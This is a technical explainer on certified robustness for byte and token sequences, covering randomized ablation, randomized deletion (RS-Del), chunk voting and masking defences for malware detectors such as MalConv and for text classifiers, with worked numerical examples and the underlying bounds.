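# Certified robustness to sparse edits and deletions in byte and token sequences

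## What a robustness certificate for a sequence of bytes or tokens promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer on one input and on every input close to it. Most work on such proofs has concerned images, but sequences raise their own problems and matter in practice. A malware detector reads the bytes of a program file and labels the file malicious or benign. A prompt filter reads the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a message to a language model and labels the message harmful or harmless. In both cases, an attacker has a motive to make small changes to the sequence until the label flips, which is often easy to do with machine-learned classifiers. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

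Designers of many defences against adversarial examples test them against known attacks and report that the attacks fail. Such defences have a poor record. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that other researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, months before the conference. A certificate covers every sequence within a stated distance of the input, so it holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing time, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

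### A ten-byte file

Take a file x of ten bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, usually written as two hexadecimal digits:

```
4D 5A 10 22 3F 41 58 60 7B 9C
```

Suppose a classifier f labels this file, x, malicious, and an attacker may make at most r changes to it. The neighbourhood N_r(x) is the set of all sequences the attacker can reach, including x itself. A certificate at radius r guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N_r(x). The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the method used can give that guarantee, so it depends on the proof technique as well as the classifier. If the certified radius is 2, the method cannot rule out a successful attack with three changes, but such an attack may not exist.

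Two scores describe a classifier over a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. With five test files the scores work out like this:

| File | True class | Classifier's answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | malicious | 2 |
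| B | malicious | malicious | 1 |
| C | benign | benign | 2 |
| D | benign | benign | 0 |
| E | malicious | benign | 2 |

Clean accuracy is 80%, because the classifier errs only on E. Certified accuracy is 60% at one change (A, B and C), 40% at two and zero at three. File E has a valid certificate, but for the wrong answer, so it counts toward neither score. Some classifiers may also abstain, returning no answer when the evidence is too weak. An abstention counts as neither correct nor certified.

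### Measuring how far a sequence has changed

Certificates for images usually limit how far the pixel values may move in total. This kind of limit does not suit bytes. Huang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 78 74 2D 00. An image-style neighbourhood around it contains sequences shifted by amounts such as −0.09 or 0.07, but bytes cannot have fractional values. Rounding to whole numbers does not solve the problem, because bytes with close values can have very different meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PC processors, 74 is the instruction "jump if equal" and 75 is "jump if not equal".

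Hamming distance avoids that trouble. It is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, whatever the size of each difference. It copes well with an attacker who overwrites bytes and badly with one who inserts them. Put a single 00 after the second byte of the toy file, and pad the original with a blank so that the lengths match:

```
original   4D 5A 10 22 3F 41 58 60 7B 9C --
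altered    4D 5A 00 10 22 3F 41 58 60 7B 9C
```

Nine of the eleven positions now differ. In a 200,000-byte file, inserting one byte near the start can change the value at almost every later position, except where the shifted bytes happen to match the originals, as in runs of zeros.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Some papers use variants that allow only some of these operations. For the two files above, the edit distance is 1. Between sequences of equal length, it never exceeds the Hamming distance, because substituting at each differing position turns one sequence into the other. A certificate for r edits therefore covers everything a Hamming certificate for r substitutions covers, as well as shifted files that the Hamming certificate leaves out.

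### Why nobody checks the neighbours one by one

Running the classifier on every neighbour would prove that none of them changes the answer, but the number of neighbours grows too quickly with the number of edits for this to be practical. It is easy for the toy file and a single edit, where there are 2,550 files with one byte overwritten, 10 with one deleted and 2,806 with one inserted. For two edits, a lower bound that Huang and colleagues quote gives about 10.8 million files. For 128 edits, the same bound gives at least 255^128, or about 10^308, whatever the length of the file, and for a 10 KB file the count exceeds 10^606.

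Randomized smoothing avoids checking every possible edit by changing the classifier. An ordinary model, called the base classifier, labels many copies of the file, each with most of its content removed. The smoothed classifier returns the majority label.

Suppose each reduced copy of the ten-byte toy file keeps two bytes and has the rest blanked out, which gives 45 possible copies, and that the base classifier labels 41 of them malicious and 4 benign. If an attacker overwrites one byte, only the nine copies that contain it can change label, so the worst case is 32 malicious to 13 benign. Two overwritten bytes affect 17 copies, which leaves 24 to 21 at worst. Three affect 24 copies and could reverse the majority. The file's certified radius is therefore two substitutions, and computing it takes 45 runs of the base classifier.

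The argument uses only the vote count and the share of copies that a given number of edits can touch, so the method works with any base classifier that one can query. However, a classifier trained on whole files tends to do badly on fragments, so developers train the base classifier on reduced copies.

Keeping fewer bytes in each copy allows a larger certified radius but makes the base classifier's task harder, a trade-off that recurs throughout the field. With two bytes kept, even a unanimous vote of 45–0 certifies at most two substitutions, because three could switch 24 votes. With one byte kept, there are only ten copies and each substitution affects just one, so a unanimous vote certifies four. But the base classifier then has to recognise malware from a single byte, and the vote may be nowhere near unanimous.

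The count above pairs each copy of the original file with the copy of the altered file that keeps the same positions, and an insertion breaks that pairing. RS-Del, Huang and colleagues' method, deletes bytes at random and closes the gaps, and its proof also covers insertions and deletions.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

A file of realistic size has too many reduced copies to count every vote. There are more than 10^135 ways to keep 50 bytes out of 10,000. Smoothing therefore estimates the vote from a random sample, and the estimate can be too high.

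Suppose the classifier labels 3,600 of 4,000 sampled copies malicious. The sample share is 0.9, but the true share over all copies might be a little lower. The certificate therefore replaces the sample share with a lower confidence bound, a number that is at or below the true share with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small error rate that the user picks. For these counts and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.892.

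A larger sample can increase the certified radius for the same classifier, up to the limit set by the true share of copies classified as malicious. In the toy example, two overwritten bytes affect 17 of the 45 possible copies, a share of 0.378. Subtracting this from the lower bound of 0.892 leaves 0.514, still a majority. If the sample had only 100 copies, 90 of them classified as malicious, the bound would be about 0.84 and the worst case about 0.46, so the certified radius would fall from two to one.

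For each file, Huang and colleagues pick the label from 1,000 copies, then compute the bound from 4,000 fresh ones at α = 0.05. They use fresh copies because the label that leads in a sample tends to look stronger in that sample than it is. If the bound falls below the threshold for winning (one half when there are two classes), the procedure abstains. On their main set of Windows programs, it abstained on 0.2% of files at a deletion rate of 99.5% and on 3.4% at 99.9%, where each copy keeps about one byte in a thousand.

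The guarantee holds with probability 1 − α for each file, where the probability is over the random sampling of copies and does not depend on the attacker's skill. With α = 0.05, up to 50 in every 1,000 bounds could on average lie above the true share. Most of these errors would be slight and would matter only where they pushed the radius past the next whole number. The certificate is about the vote over all copies, but a working detector has to sample again when it classifies the altered file. If the true vote on that file is close, the detector may abstain or, because of an unlucky sample, misclassify a file that the certificate covers.

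Sampling is unnecessary if there are few enough reduced copies to classify them all. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids sampling for malware by chunk voting. It cuts the file into between 4 and 24 blocks of equal size, classifies each block alone and takes the majority. Suppose the toy file is cut into five blocks of two bytes and all five are classified as malicious. An attacker who overwrites two neighbouring bytes can change at most two blocks, so the vote is 3–2 at worst and the label stays the same. The certificate takes only five runs of the base classifier, and the same file always gives the same vote, so there is no α and no abstention. But the neighbourhood excludes insertions, because one byte inserted at the front of the file changes the contents of all five blocks, and the vote count then guarantees nothing.

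### Windows programs and MalConv

Most of the certified results on bytes concern Windows programs, whose file layout determines what an attacker can change without breaking the program. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout of the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file opens with a DOS header and a short stub program, both left over from an older operating system. Modern Windows needs only two parts of the DOS header, the signature MZ (4D 5A in hexadecimal, the first two bytes of the toy file) and a four-byte pointer to the PE header. The PE header gives the type of processor and other basic facts. The optional header, which every program needs despite its name, gives the information for loading. The section table then lists each section's name, position in the file, memory address and permissions. The sections themselves follow, with code usually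 in .text and data in others.

Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed number, the file alignment, and zeros fill the gap before the next section, called slack space. With an alignment of 512 bytes, a section with 700 bytes of content takes up 1,024 bytes, including 324 bytes of slack space. Anything after the last section is the overlay, which Windows does not load into memory as part of the program.

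An attacker can therefore write in several places without breaking the program. A patch overwrites a contiguous block, for instance in the DOS header or in slack space. An append adds bytes at the end of the file, in the overlay. An insertion adds bytes inside the file, and the attacker then has to correct the positions in the section table and any other offsets that have moved. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, point out that with such corrections a program's contents can be arranged in almost any order. Even edit distance measures such rearrangements poorly, because moving a block of 10,000 bytes can take 20,000 edits (10,000 deletions and 10,000 insertions) without changing what the program does.

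The detector in that 2017 paper is MalConv, a convolutional neural network that classifies a Windows program from its raw bytes. It first replaces each byte with a learned vector of eight numbers, because bytes with nearby values are not necessarily alike. It then applies 128 filters, each spanning 500 bytes and moving along the file in steps of 500. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file (global max pooling), and a final layer classifies the file from the 128 responses. The original model accepts up to 2 MB; implementations generally cut longer files and pad shorter ones. Max pooling suits files whose parts can move, since a pattern counts wherever it appears. It also helps attackers, who, as Demetrio and colleagues note, can put hostile bytes anywhere as long as the responses to them outweigh those to the real program. *Bytes to Threats* (2026)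 describes newer detectors that use Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but MalConv remains the usual base classifier in the certified work of 2023 and 2024.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves only that a classifier's label is stable under a limited number of changes, not that the label is correct. File E in the table above is malicious, but the classifier labels it benign, and the certificate at radius 2 guarantees that the label will stay benign under any two changes. An attacker does not need to modify such a file to evade detection. A smoothed classifier can miss more malicious files than an ordinary one. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, with false alarms held to about 0.5% of benign files, plain MalConv missed 1.8% of malicious programs, while the smoothed version at a deletion rate of 99.5% missed 6.8%.

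A neighbourhood can also be too wide for the task. The same paper gives the sentences "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word and have opposite meanings. A sentiment classifier that labels the first correctly, with a certificate at radius one, must mislabel the second. Work on text sometimes restricts the neighbourhood to synonyms for this reason.

The certificate for a malicious file covers every file in its neighbourhood, including many that do not run at all, such as those with a damaged MZ signature. This extra coverage is harmless. Certifiers prove more than they need because nobody has a usable description of exactly those files that behave like the original. The result is conservative, since the attacker has fewer working options than the proof allows for, and the detector may withstand more edits than the certified radius indicates. The radius can also make the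 defence look stronger than it is, because the number of edits doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Appending a megabyte of junk to the overlay takes one line of code and counts as about a million edits.

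## Randomized ablation: guarantees against overwritten bytes and words

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) develops, for images, the method behind the 45-copy count on the ten-byte file. The attacker can change only a few pixels but can set them to any value, just as someone could overwrite a few bytes of a program. Randomized ablation keeps k of an input's d positions, chosen at random, and masks the rest before the base classifier votes.

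### How the bound follows from counting

Suppose x′ differs from the original input x at r positions. Both are masked except at the same k randomly chosen positions. If none of the r changed positions is kept, the two masked copies are identical, and the base classifier must give them the same label. Its vote can differ only when at least one changed position is kept.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. There are C(d, k) possible sets of kept positions, and C(d−r, k) of them avoid all the changed ones. The share of copies that the attacker can touch is therefore

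```
Δ = 1 − C(d−r, k) / C(d, k)
```

Let p be the share of x's copies that vote for the winning class, and p′ the share of x′'s copies that vote for the same class. Untouched copies contribute the same amount to both shares, and touched copies contribute between 0 and Δ to each. So p′ is at least p − Δ, and if p − Δ is above one half, the same class wins on x′. Δ depends only on how many positions changed, so the bound holds for any r positions the attacker chooses and anything they write there.

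For the ten-byte file with two bytes kept and two overwritten, the formula gives 1 − 28/45 ≈ 0.378, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that each copy of a 10,000-byte file keeps 50 bytes, and that the classifier labels 3,600 of 4,000 sampled copies malicious. The lower confidence bound on p is then 0.892, as before.

| Bytes overwritten | Share of copies touched | Guaranteed malicious share |
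|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.887 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.843 |
| 50 | 22.2% | 0.670 |
| 98 | 39.0% | 0.502 |
| 99 | 39.3% | 0.499 |

The certified radius is 98 bytes. Even a unanimous vote would raise it only to 137, because 138 overwritten bytes touch more than half of the copies.

When k is small compared with d, Δ is close to 1 − (1 − k/d)^r, so for a given r it depends almost entirely on k/d, the share of the file that each copy keeps. A detector that keeps 0.5% of every file can certify at most about 137 overwritten bytes, whether the file has ten thousand bytes or ten million. Keeping 50 bytes of a 1 MB file would raise the limit to nearly 13,800, but the base classifier would then have to recognise malware from those 50 bytes.

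With more than two classes, requiring an outright majority can give a weaker guarantee than necessary. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, the majority rule tolerates a Δ just under 0.1. Levine and Feizi also give a rule that only requires the top class to stay ahead after it loses Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, which here allows a Δ up to 0.275. However, this rule needs confidence bounds that hold for all the classes at once, which makes each bound looser. Their experiments used the majority rule, with 1,000 copies to pick the class and 10,000 to bound its share.

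### A symbol for missing content

A masked position needs a marker that the base classifier can distinguish from content. For grey images, Levine and Feizi feed each pixel of brightness s to the network as the pair (s, 1 − s). White is then (1, 0), black is (0, 1), and a masked pixel is (0, 0), which is not the encoding of any real pixel.

The proof works without this marker. Two copies that keep the same positions are identical if the original and edited inputs agree there, whatever fixed value fills the rest, even plain black. But the marker affects the votes. If black also meant "masked", the network could not distinguish a dark pixel from a missing one, so it would mislabel more copies, which would lower p and therefore the radius.

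A scheme that Lee and colleagues published in the same year leaves each value in place with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one, so the network has to infer which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi compared this scheme with their own, which masks values instead, on an input the size of an ImageNet photograph (150,528 colour values). They set both schemes to certify one changed value from the same vote share. Masking keeps 14,521 values and 116,168 bits of information about the original, while random replacement keeps slightly more values but only about 50,590 bits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median certificate was 8 pixels for masking and 4 for random replacement.

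The marker for a missing pixel can work well even if some real pixels share its value. When Levine and Feizi replaced the pairs with the average grey of the training images, the median fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and did not change on another dataset. The average grey is uncommon in both datasets, so the network could still mostly distinguish missing pixels from real ones.

No byte value is free to mark ablated positions, because real programs contain all 256. Even 00, the obvious choice, also fills slack space. Byte-level defences therefore need a 257th symbol. MalConv already has one, the padding symbol it uses for short files. The defences below reuse it and represent it as a vector of zeros.

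### Certificates on images

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi trained a small convolutional network on masked digits and varied the number of pixels kept. The table gives their results. The median certified radius is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The last column is the largest radius any image can have, calculated from the formula above for a unanimous vote.

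| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Radius from a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

The limit is high when only 10 pixels are kept, but the votes are too divided to come near it. Keeping 100 pixels makes the votes nearly unanimous but lowers the limit. The best median is 8 pixels, about 1% of the image.

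On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best median certificate was 7 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 78.25% against 93.02% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and 50,176 pixels per image, a test on 400 images with k = 1,000 kept pixels gave a median of 16 and a clean accuracy of 61%, against 76.15% without smoothing. The many misclassified images lowered that median, which was 33 among images certified for the correct class. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 34 pixels at this setting, so for most of those images a better network could add almost nothing, and a larger certificate would require a smaller k.

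Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with a search that uses only the classifier's outputs. The attack had to change 31 pixels on the median image, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the strongest earlier defence. The certificate rules out successful attacks that change fewer than 9 pixels on a typical digit, so the smallest successful attack changes between 9 and 31.

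Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) surpassed these figures in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, reaching a median of 13 pixels on MNIST without masking or sampling. Their classifier, Box-NN, learns a set of labelled boxes, each of which gives an allowed brightness range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range, and the image takes the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one, so the gap between two distances shrinks by at most 2. If the nearest box is 4 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 15 away, the gap is 11, and changing any 5 pixels cannot change the label.

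Part of the improvement over ablation comes from loose counting in the original ablation proof, since a tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues in 2022 had already raised the ablation median from 8 to 10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, Box-NN reached 22 and ablation reached 16. Ablation still does better at small radii, and Pal and colleagues tested only these two simple datasets. Box-NN does not carry over easily to programs, because ranges of byte values, unlike ranges of brightness, are mostly not meaningful.

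### Masked words

Earlier certificates for text covered synonym swaps and assumed that the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed that assumption with RanMASK, which applies randomized ablation to words. It masks a fixed percentage of the words in a text, called the masking rate, and classifies the text by a vote over many masked copies. The base classifier can be a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so it already has a mask symbol and the masked copies resemble its training data. A changed word counts as one change whether the attacker swaps in a synonym or writes "fo0tba1l" for "football".

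Zeng and colleagues report that over half of the texts in AG News, a set of news items on four topics, keep their correct label under any change to five words. For SST-2, a set of film review sentences labeled positive or negative, the figure is two words. *MaskPure* (2024), a later variant of the method, lists RanMASK's results on AG News by masking rate. Masking 40% of the words gives a clean accuracy of 96.2% and a median guarantee of one changed word. At 80% the figures are 92.0% and three words, and at 90% they are 91.1% and five.

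The theorem behind RanMASK differs from Levine and Feizi's only in multiplying Δ by β, the probability that a copy votes for the winning class given that it keeps at least one changed word. This is sound because changing the vote of a copy that already voted for another class doesn't reduce the winning class's share. However, β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the attacker can push β towards 1 by picking words that appear mostly in copies that vote for the winning class. *MaskPure* describes estimating β by p, the overall share of votes for the class, in line with Zeng and colleagues' procedure. This estimate is reasonable for randomly chosen words but too low for the worst choice.

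The value of β can change the certified radius. For example, masking 90% of a 40-word news item leaves four words in each copy, and at least one of five changed words appears in 42.7% of the copies. If the lower bound on p is 0.9, then with β = 1 the guaranteed share is 0.9 − 0.427 = 0.473, which is not a majority, so the certified radius is four words. With β = 0.9, the share is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.427 = 0.516, and the radius is five words.

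Some of the listed medians are higher than the theorem allows. At a masking rate of 40%, each word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so changing one word leaves at most 40% of them untouched. No value of β can turn that into a guaranteed majority, so the theorem allows no certificate, yet the table gives a median of one word. The same is true at 50%. At 60% and 70%, the table lists two words, which is also more than the formula allows for a 40-word text. Counting one word too many would produce this pattern, but the table alone is not enough to establish the cause. Until someone recomputes the certificates with β = 1, it is safer to read the five words on AG News as four or five.

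Masking also reduces accuracy. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) compares several defences for text and finds that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy than the others and needs a well-chosen masking rate to withstand attacks. *RobustMask* (2025) still uses random word masking, applying it to ranking models, which order documents by their relevance to a query. It certifies these models against people who edit a few words to change a document's position.

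### Masked bytes

Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, applied masking to Windows programs, with MalConv as the base classifier. Because program files vary widely in length, their detector masks each byte independently with a set probability instead of keeping a fixed number of bytes. They chose a probability of 0.2 after trying five values from 0.1 to 0.5. On unmodified files of up to 1 MB, the masked detector was about as accurate as plain MalConv (97.61% against 98.03%).

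The masked detector did far better than plain MalConv under attack. When an attack inserted around 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section of malicious programs, MalConv detected 40.8% of the altered files and the masked detector 67.0%. GAMMA adds content from benign programs, and in the setting hardest for MalConv, the detection rates were 36.2% for MalConv and 78.8% for the masked detector. A third attack opens up unused gaps inside the file and fills them. In a smaller test of 100 files, MalConv detected 14% and the masked detector 81%. The masked detector took 3.4 seconds per decision with 100 copies, compared with 0.016 seconds for a single run of MalConv.

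Gibert and colleagues report no certified radius, and their masking rates are too low to certify even one overwritten byte. Suppose the detector masks each byte with probability 0.2, every copy of the original file votes malicious, and the attacker overwrites one byte. Only the 20% of copies that hide that byte are sure to keep their votes, because the base classifier could change its vote on all the others. Even at 0.5, the highest rate they tried, only half of the votes are sure to remain, which is not a majority. To certify 100 overwritten bytes from a unanimous vote, the detector would have to mask more than 99.3% of the file. The light masking that kept accuracy high in their tests disrupts attacks that rely on a precise arrangement of bytes, but there is no guarantee that every attack relies on one.

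Gibert and Manya (2025), in *ByteShield*, replace scattered masked bytes with one long contiguous mask. The mask typically covers half of the file and moves in steps of 1% of the file's length, which gives 50 copies. The detector classifies the file as malicious if it classifies at least T of the copies as malicious, with T = 2 in the main tests. A majority is unnecessary because nobody has a reason to make a benign program look malicious. If the attacker's payload is in one piece that is shorter than the mask, the detector should classify a copy that hides all of it as malicious.

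Gibert and Manya inserted payloads of 10% to 100% of the original file's size into 500 malicious programs. Plain MalConv's detection rate dropped from 98% to around 20% at the smallest payload. Chunk voting did better at small payloads, but its detection rate fell to almost zero when the payload was as large as the program. ByteShield with masks of 40% or 50% did best, including when the attacker split the payload across several places. It took 0.023 seconds per file with 50 copies, compared with 0.19 seconds for randomized deletion with 100.

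ByteShield resists attacks but provides no certificates. Gibert and Manya argue that trying a mask at every position would guarantee hiding any single payload no longer than the mask, but concede that formal certification "remains challenging". Attackers can scatter a payload so that no one mask covers it, and trying every mask position takes too long. A 1 MB file would need 500,000 masked copies, or roughly four minutes at the speed they measured.

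For a contiguous block of overwritten bytes, their argument comes close to a real certificate. Suppose T = 1 and the masked copies of the original file, one for each mask position, all vote malicious. If the attacker overwrites a block no longer than the mask, at least one masked copy of the modified file hides the whole block. That copy is identical to the original file's copy with the mask in the same position, so it votes malicious and the detector catches the file.

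This property does not hold at the start of the file with the settings Gibert and Manya use. Only the first mask position covers the first byte, so one copy in 50 hides a payload that begins there, for instance in the DOS header. With T = 2, the detector needs another malicious vote from a copy in which the payload is at least partly visible. Lowering T to 1 would remove the need for a second vote but raise the false alarm rate to 2.4% of benign files with 50 copies. The argument does not cover inserted payloads, because a masked copy of the longer file is not a masked copy of the original.

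### One inserted byte

An insertion breaks the pairing of copies in Levine and Feizi's proof. The ten-byte file, with its 41 malicious votes out of 45 and its certified radius of two substitutions, shows how much of the guarantee is lost. The attacker again inserts a single 00 after the second byte. Suppose that the detector reads ten positions and cuts off anything after them:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
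original   4D 5A 10 22 3F 41 58 60 7B 9C
altered    4D 5A 00 10 22 3F 41 58 60 7B
```

Only positions 1 and 2 hold the same bytes as before, so the Hamming distance is eight. Of the 45 pairs of copies, only the pair that keeps positions 1 and 2 still matches, and the other 44 could vote differently. The formula gives Δ = 1 − C(2, 2)/C(10, 2) = 44/45. Subtracting 44 from the 41 malicious votes gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

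An insertion's effect on Hamming distance depends on its position. In the 10,000-byte file with a certified radius of 98, a byte inserted 50 places before the end changes at most 50 positions if the detector cuts the file at its old length, so the certificate still covers it. Appended bytes can also stay within the guarantee if the detector pads every file to a common length and masks over that whole length, because each one then replaces a padding symbol and counts as one substitution. But attacks that open gaps between the headers and the sections, like those in Gibert and colleagues' tests, shift every byte after the gap, and a higher masking rate would not have brought them under a Hamming certificate.

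Text has the same problem. "The team won the final" and "Yesterday the team won the final" differ at every position, and RanMASK's theorem applies only to texts of equal length. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that rewrites whole phrases as well as single words.

The classifier may still label the altered file correctly. After the 00 is inserted, the detector still reads nine of the original ten bytes, and most copies of the altered file still show some of them. For example, one copy of the original keeps 4D and 22 at positions 1 and 4, and one copy of the altered file keeps the same two bytes at positions 1 and 5. The two copies differ only in the number of masked positions between the bytes, two in the first and three in the second. If the detector deleted the masked positions,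 both copies would read 4D 22.

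## Randomized deletion: how RS-Del proves an edit-distance guarantee

RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, bases its certificate on the fact that random deletion can reduce different inputs to the same sequence, as with the two copies that both read 4D 22. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions in any combination.

### From a file to a radius

RS-Del has one main setting, the deletion rate p_del. It makes a reduced copy of a file by deleting each byte independently with probability p_del and joining the remaining bytes in their original order. At p_del = 0.995, a copy of a 200,000-byte file has about 1,000 bytes. The number varies from copy to copy, whereas Levine and Feizi's ablation always keeps k positions.

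The rest of the procedure for one file has three steps:

1. Choose the label with the most votes among the first 1,000 copies. (Class-specific thresholds, explained below, can change this rule.)
2. Compute μ, the lower confidence bound on that label's vote share, from 4,000 fresh copies.
3. Return the label and the certified radius, which is log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del, rounded down. Here ν is the share the label needs in order to win, 0.5 with two classes and no special thresholds. If μ is below ν, abstain instead.

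Only the radius formula is particular to deletion.

The base classifier has to label incomplete files. This rules out detectors that run a program and observe its behavior, because a program missing 99.5% of its bytes will not run. Huang and colleagues suggest that such detectors could instead apply the deletions to the recorded list of system calls.

### Training on deleted copies

Huang and colleagues train MalConv on reduced copies instead of the original files. Poor training leads to smaller radii or wrong labels but cannot invalidate a certificate, because the proof holds for any base classifier.

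During training only, every copy keeps at least 500 bytes, the width of one MalConv filter. At p_del = 0.995, this minimum affects files shorter than about 100,000 bytes. When the detector classifies such a file, it typically gives the network copies shorter than any used in training, and so probably loses some votes on small programs.

At a deletion rate of 95%, the network needed about 50 passes through the training data to converge, compared with 15 for plain MalConv. A version that masked 95% of the bytes needed 90 passes, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the mask symbols from overwhelming the few real bytes.

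### Why deletion covers the other edits

Random deletion alone can defend against insertions and substitutions because smoothing only has to make the reduced copies of two nearby files hard to tell apart. Deletion also keeps the copies short, which saves computing time.

Suppose p_del = 0.8 and the base classifier labels 95% of the ten-byte file's copies malicious. The attacker inserts a 00, which deletion removes from each copy of the altered file with probability 0.8. Bytes are deleted independently, so the copies without the inserted byte have the same distribution as copies of the original file, and the base classifier labels 95% of them malicious. In the worst case, it labels all the other copies benign, so the altered file's malicious share is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

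Now suppose the attacker deletes a byte instead. Copies of the altered file have the same distribution as the copies of the original that are missing that byte, which are 80% of the total. Only 5% of the original's copies are benign. In the worst case, all of them are among this 80% and make up 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% of it, so the malicious share of the altered file is at least 93.75%.

Overwriting a byte combines the two cases. The original and altered files share nine bytes, and random deletion removes the tenth from each with probability 0.8. Copies without the tenth byte contribute equally to the malicious share for both files. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of copies are all classified as malicious for the original and benign for the altered file, so the malicious share falls by 20 points, to 75%.

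The nine untouched bytes are a common subsequence of the two files, a sequence that deletion alone can produce from either one. Huang and colleagues build their proof around the longest common subsequence, because the longer it is, the fewer bytes deletion must remove before the copies match. They pair each way of reducing the original to part of this subsequence with a way of reducing the altered file to the same part. The two probabilities in a pair differ only by a factor that is a power of p_del. For example, the original yields 4D 22 by keeping two bytes and deleting eight, while the file with the extra 00 yields it by keeping the same two and deleting nine, which is p_del times as likely.

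### The bound for any mix of edits

Suppose the attacker makes i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions. A copy of the original contains only untouched bytes if deletion removes the d + s bytes that the attacker deleted or overwrote. A copy of the altered file contains only untouched bytes if deletion removes the i + s new ones. Let c be the malicious share among copies made from the untouched bytes alone, let μ′ be the altered file's malicious share, and write p for p_del. Then

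```
original file:   μ  ≤ p^(d+s) · c + 1 − p^(d+s)
altered file:    μ′ ≥ p^(i+s) · c
together:        μ′ ≥ p^(i−d) · (μ − 1 + p^(d+s))
```

The first line assumes that every copy of the original containing a byte the edit removes is classified as malicious, and the second that every copy of the altered input containing a new byte is classified as benign. The last line eliminates c. Its right-hand side increases with μ, so the inequality still holds when a lower confidence bound replaces the true share.

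To find the worst mix of r edits in total, substitute r = i + d + s and rearrange the bound:

```
μ′ ≥ p^(−d) · ( p^r − (1 − μ) · p^i )
```

For a fixed r, more insertions make p^i smaller, so less is subtracted inside the bracket. More deletions make the factor p^(−d) larger. If the bracket is positive, as any useful certificate requires, the bound is therefore lowest when i and d are both zero and all the edits are substitutions:

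```
μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + p^r
```

A substitution is the worst edit because it can both remove copies with malicious votes and add copies with benign votes. An insertion only adds copies, and a deletion only removes them.

The label stays the same if μ − 1 + p^r ≥ ν, or equivalently if p^r ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log p, which reverses the inequality because log p is negative, gives the radius formula in the last step of the procedure. The table applies this formula at p_del = 0.995 and ν = 0.5 to a nearly unanimous vote and a more divided one. A lower bound of 0.99 requires about 3,970 malicious votes out of 4,000.

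| Edits the attacker makes | Guaranteed share after r edits | Condition on p^r | Radius, μ = 0.99 | Radius, μ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind, or substitutions only | μ − 1 + p^r | at least 1 + ν − μ | 134 | 44 |
| Insertions only | μ · p^r | at least ν/μ | 136 | 67 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r | at least (1 − μ)/(1 − ν) | 780 | 101 |

The large radius for deletions depends on a nearly unanimous vote. An attacker who only deletes cannot add content and can only make existing benign votes more common. The attacker must raise the benign share of votes from 1% to 50% at μ = 0.99, but only from 30% to 50% at μ = 0.70.

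Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 edits of any kind at this deletion rate, whatever the length of the file. The limit is 68 at p_del = 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. Sampling can reduce the certified radius slightly. If all 4,000 sampled copies are classified as malicious, μ is about 0.99925 and the radius is 137, which is also the median that Huang and colleagues measured on their main set of Windows programs.

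RS-Del covers insertions and deletions without weakening the formula for substitutions. In the earlier example of a 10,000-byte file, ablation certified 98 substitutions, while deletion with p_del = 0.995 and the same vote certifies 99 edits of any kind. Huang and colleagues prove that the deletion bound is never below the ablation bound when both methods hide the same fraction of the file and reach the same vote share. This is because independent deletions are slightly more likely to remove all r changed bytes than a fixed number of kept positions is to miss them all. In practice the vote shares may differ, because a copy with bytes deleted no longer shows where the remaining bytes came from.

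### Which way to count the edits

In Huang and colleagues' table of radii, the entries for insertions and deletions are swapped relative to ours. With the values above, their formula for deletions gives 136 and their formula for insertions gives 780. This is because they define the neighbourhood by the edits that turn the changed file back into the original. If the attacker inserts a byte, recovering the original requires deleting it, so the attack appears in the row for deletions. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the attacker's budget in the opposite direction, from the original to the changed file. The main radius is unaffected, because a path of r mixed edits has the same length in either direction.

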